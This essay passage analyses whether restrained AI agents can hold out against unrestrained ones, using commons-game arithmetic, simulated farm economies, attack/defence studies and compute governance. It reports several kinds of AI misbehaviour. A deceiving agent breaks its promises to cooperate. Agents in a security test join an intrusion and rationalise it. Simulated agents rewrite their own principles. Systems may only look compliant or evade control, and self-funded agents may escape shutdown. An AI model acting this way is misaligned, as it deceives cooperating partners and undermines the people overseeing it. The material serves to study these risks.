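The commons game can test this argument. Normally, a lone taker ends up with 37 and the nine others with 27 each. If the group shuts the taker out of the common return, the taker has only its 10 units. The other 90 triple to 270, which the nine others divide, so they get 30 each, the same as if everyone had held back. Adding takers doesn't change the share of those who hold back. With three takers, the remaining 70 units triple to 210, and the other seven players still get 30 each.

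In practice, the group might not catch every taker, and an excluded taker might earn something elsewhere. An owner deciding whether to take compares the 30 from restraint with the average earnings from taking. But plex's argument compares the taker with its rivals, since whoever earns more can grow faster. An undetected taker earns 10 more than each of the others, and an excluded one earns 20 less, so takers fall behind on average once the chance of exclusion is above a third.

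| What an excluded taker earns elsewhere | Chance of exclusion that makes taking unprofitable | Chance of exclusion that stops a taker outgrowing the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 26% | Above 33% |
| 10 | Above 41% | Above 50% |
| 15 | Above 58% | Above 67% |
| 20 or more | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

Small breaches are harder to detect, as plex said, but they also gain less. A player that takes one unit gets 30.7 instead of 30, and would keep only 1 if the group excluded it, so a 2.4% chance of exclusion is enough to deter it. But few federations would expel a member over one unit, and a milder penalty would need a higher chance of detection to work as a deterrent.

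So restraint can survive in this game if the group can identify and exclude the taker, and if the taker can't do as well outside the group. Whether real agents meet these conditions depends on the value of membership, the balance between attack and defence, differences in capability, and control of computing power.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared a game in which agents could withhold cooperation from a cheat with one in which they couldn't. The agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, with some told to be benevolent and others to deceive. In the first game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, simulated selection eliminated the deceivers when the agents could send messages.

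In the other game, four agents chose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up the waste that stops apples growing. An agent could harvest without ever cleaning, and the others could not exclude it. When the agents could send messages, a lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 a round, and each of the others earned 1.38. Without messages, the deceiver earned 3.76 and the others 2.14 each. The deceiver had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, and the others cleaned more than they did without messages. The two games also differed in the number of players and in whether messages were private, so the ability to exclude agents may not fully explain the different results.

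### Refusing to trade

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tests plex's objection most directly. In its model, some farms grow hops and others grow barley, and a farm must trade with a farm of the other kind to make beer. Each farm then divides its beer between people and its own expansion. Sharing with people slows a farm's growth, so selection works against sharing.

Suppose restrained farms give people a share *s* of their beer and refuse to trade with selfish farms, which make up a fraction *x* of the population. A restrained farm meets a willing partner with probability 1 − *x* and reinvests 1 − *s* of its beer. A selfish farm meets one with probability *x* and reinvests everything. The restrained farms therefore grow faster as long as

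*x* < (1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*).

Restrained farms that give away half their beer can resist selfish farms that make up as much as a third of the population. If they give away only a tenth, the limit rises to about 47%, so restraint is easier to defend when it requires giving up less. Beyond the limit, refusing to trade hurts the restrained farms more than the selfish ones, because there are then enough selfish farms to trade with each other. In the commons game, this corresponds to each taker outside being able to earn more as the number of takers there grows.

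Refusing selfish partners isn't quite enough, because a farm that shares but trades with anyone does just as well while selfish farms are rare. The habit of refusing can then disappear before it is needed. Chassang's strictest farms also refuse partners that aren't equally selective, but even they lose in the long run if farms keep changing at random. When these strict farms give away half, selfish farms can take over after reaching only a third of the population, while restrained farms need two-thirds to win it back.

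*Pragmatic* farms avoid this by sharing and refusing partners only while they are a large enough majority. Chassang tested all these rules with 100 farms run by GPT-6 Luna, running each set of starting rules ten times for 100 rounds. In this test, the pragmatic farms relaxed their rules under pressure but did not stop sharing completely.

| Starting rules | Share of beer that went to people | Total beer for people | Successful trades |
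|---|---|---|---|
| Give people half | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners that aren't selective | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Relax these rules when others share little | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

None of the rules lasted. In the final 20 rounds, people got only about 6% of the beer under the first three, and the pragmatic farms' share was falling too. But the test was harsh, because in every round each farm had a one-in-four chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, and all the farms revised their rules to improve their results. Hospitals that put their order limits in a separate program the agents can't edit should see much less drift.

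The pragmatic approach suits some limits better than others. A treaty could reasonably suspend its limit on dressings once most members ignore it. But if it suspended a ban on hacking for the same reason, the agents it had restrained would become the danger the ban was meant to prevent.

Restrained agents can also be persuaded to abandon their restraint, even when unrestrained agents aren't outgrowing them. In the OpenAI security test that reached Hugging Face's systems, agents shared techniques on a message board they had set up. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", while another refused because the intrusion was "clearly unethical". *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Refusing to trade would not have stopped this, because the agents were spreading advice. Chassang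 recommends tracking the files that a misbehaving agent has created or used, and cutting off other agents' access to them.

### What membership is worth

The LessWrong reader who questioned the speed of convergence also proposed giving an AI access to people's collective intelligence if it follows certain rules. An agent would accept this if access were worth more to it than the freedom it gave up.

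Lo and Zhao work out when selection would favour such a bargain. In their model, related AI systems occasionally fail together and need help to recover. Some use part of their resources to provide a service to people, and the rest use everything to copy themselves. Suppose a shared failure has a 2% chance of happening in each generation, and the service takes 10% of a system's resources. If people help only the systems that served them, and the systems can't recover by themselves, selection favours a family of systems in which 20% provide the service.

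That share falls to zero if people direct their help correctly less than about 86% of the time, or if an AI's own capacity to recover exceeds about a fifth of what people can provide. Regular rewards work better than help in emergencies. If people never reward the wrong system, a reward worth 10% of a system's normal income is enough to make every system provide the service. With 75% accuracy, the reward has to be 20%.

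These results are purely theoretical, but they agree with the table for the commons game. A federation needs benefits that it can withhold from the right agents and that they can't easily replace. Civic AI would use government contracts as such a benefit, by having governments buy only systems that outsiders can audit and citizens' assemblies govern. Access to those contracts could matter a great deal to a company that sells to hospitals but very little to one that trades on financial markets.

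Harsher penalties are not a full substitute. Lo and Zhao find that when people judge compliance imperfectly, a very strong penalty can favour systems that only look compliant or that evade control.

### Attack and defence

An excluded agent might break in and take what it wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains in its first update why it is hard to judge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender has a chance to notice it at each one.

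Suppose a supplier's ordering system has 100 flaws and the defender has a 99% chance of fixing each one. There is still a 63% chance that at least one remains. If the attacker then needs five steps, each with a 20% chance of detection, it completes them undetected about a third of the time, so the attack succeeds 21% of the time overall. Doubling the chance of detection at each step would cut this to 5%, even if the defender fixed no additional flaws.

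In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended the same systems in hacking contests. Attack and defence success rates did not differ significantly when a defence had to keep the service running to count. This is evidence that attackers don't inevitably have the advantage, though it doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. The contests left out the slow repairs common in real organisations such as hospitals.

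*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) measures the balance between attack and defence by dividing the effect of one more unit of attacking AI by the effect of one more unit of defensive AI. A ratio of 0.5 means that an attacker must add two units to cancel one unit of defence. Defence then has the advantage per unit, but an attacker that adds three units for each of the defender's still more than cancels the added defence. Tang's condition that defence be easier than attack is therefore not enough when the unrestrained side has far more resources.

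The balance between attack and defence also varies by field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study which found that attack currently has the advantage in biosecurity. To address this, Tang proposed a two-layer protocol in the conversation with plex, in which communities would establish the norm where defence is strong and the larger players would then enforce it where defence is weak. The protocol depends on most of the large players joining, which was one of the points plex doubted.

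Civic AI adds that thousands of separately owned agents have no central point whose failure would bring down the rest. This is an advantage over a single system, but a smaller one if most of those agents run on the same model.

### Stronger outsiders

An outsider that bargains better may not need to attack. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 got more of the profit than the weaker GPT-5-mini, whether buying or selling. Every negotiation ended in a deal, and the two sides together earned about as much as evenly matched pairs, so total profit alone would not have revealed the unequal split. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise found that some leading models consistently exploited weaker ones.

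By contrast, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no sign that the stronger of twelve models aimed more misaligned messages at weaker ones. Competition reduced the most capable models' profits the most. The two studies' results are compatible, because a strong negotiator can win a larger share without misleading anyone. GPT-5.2 won its larger share mainly by being willing to hold out for longer. A federation might protect its weaker members with fixed prices or a short deadline for offers, though neither study tested this.

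This protection has limits. The gap that worries plex, between people and systems that can plan much further ahead than they can, is far larger than the gap between two models from one company.

### Who controls the computing power

Today's agents usually run on computing power that a human operator provides. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines what would change if agents could earn money and buy their own. Expelling such an agent, or even persuading its owner to stop paying, might not shut it down. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations cap their agents' resources, total spending and number of copies, but an organisation can cap only the agents it deploys.

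Governments and chip suppliers could do more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models are easy to copy because they take up only about a terabyte. Controlling computing power is therefore much more effective before someone trains a dangerous model than afterwards.

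It may also weaken with time. The computing needed for a given level of capability falls each year, by estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, matching it would take about 120 chips four years from now at the slower rate, or about three chips two years from now at the faster one. Smuggling and secret stockpiles would also make the chips harder to track.

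A federation of hospitals or bus companies can't track chips across borders. Under the European test for subsidiarity, tracking them belongs at a higher level, since one country's failure affects all the others. Barnett recommends that governments act soon, while the chips are at few enough sites for inspectors to monitor.
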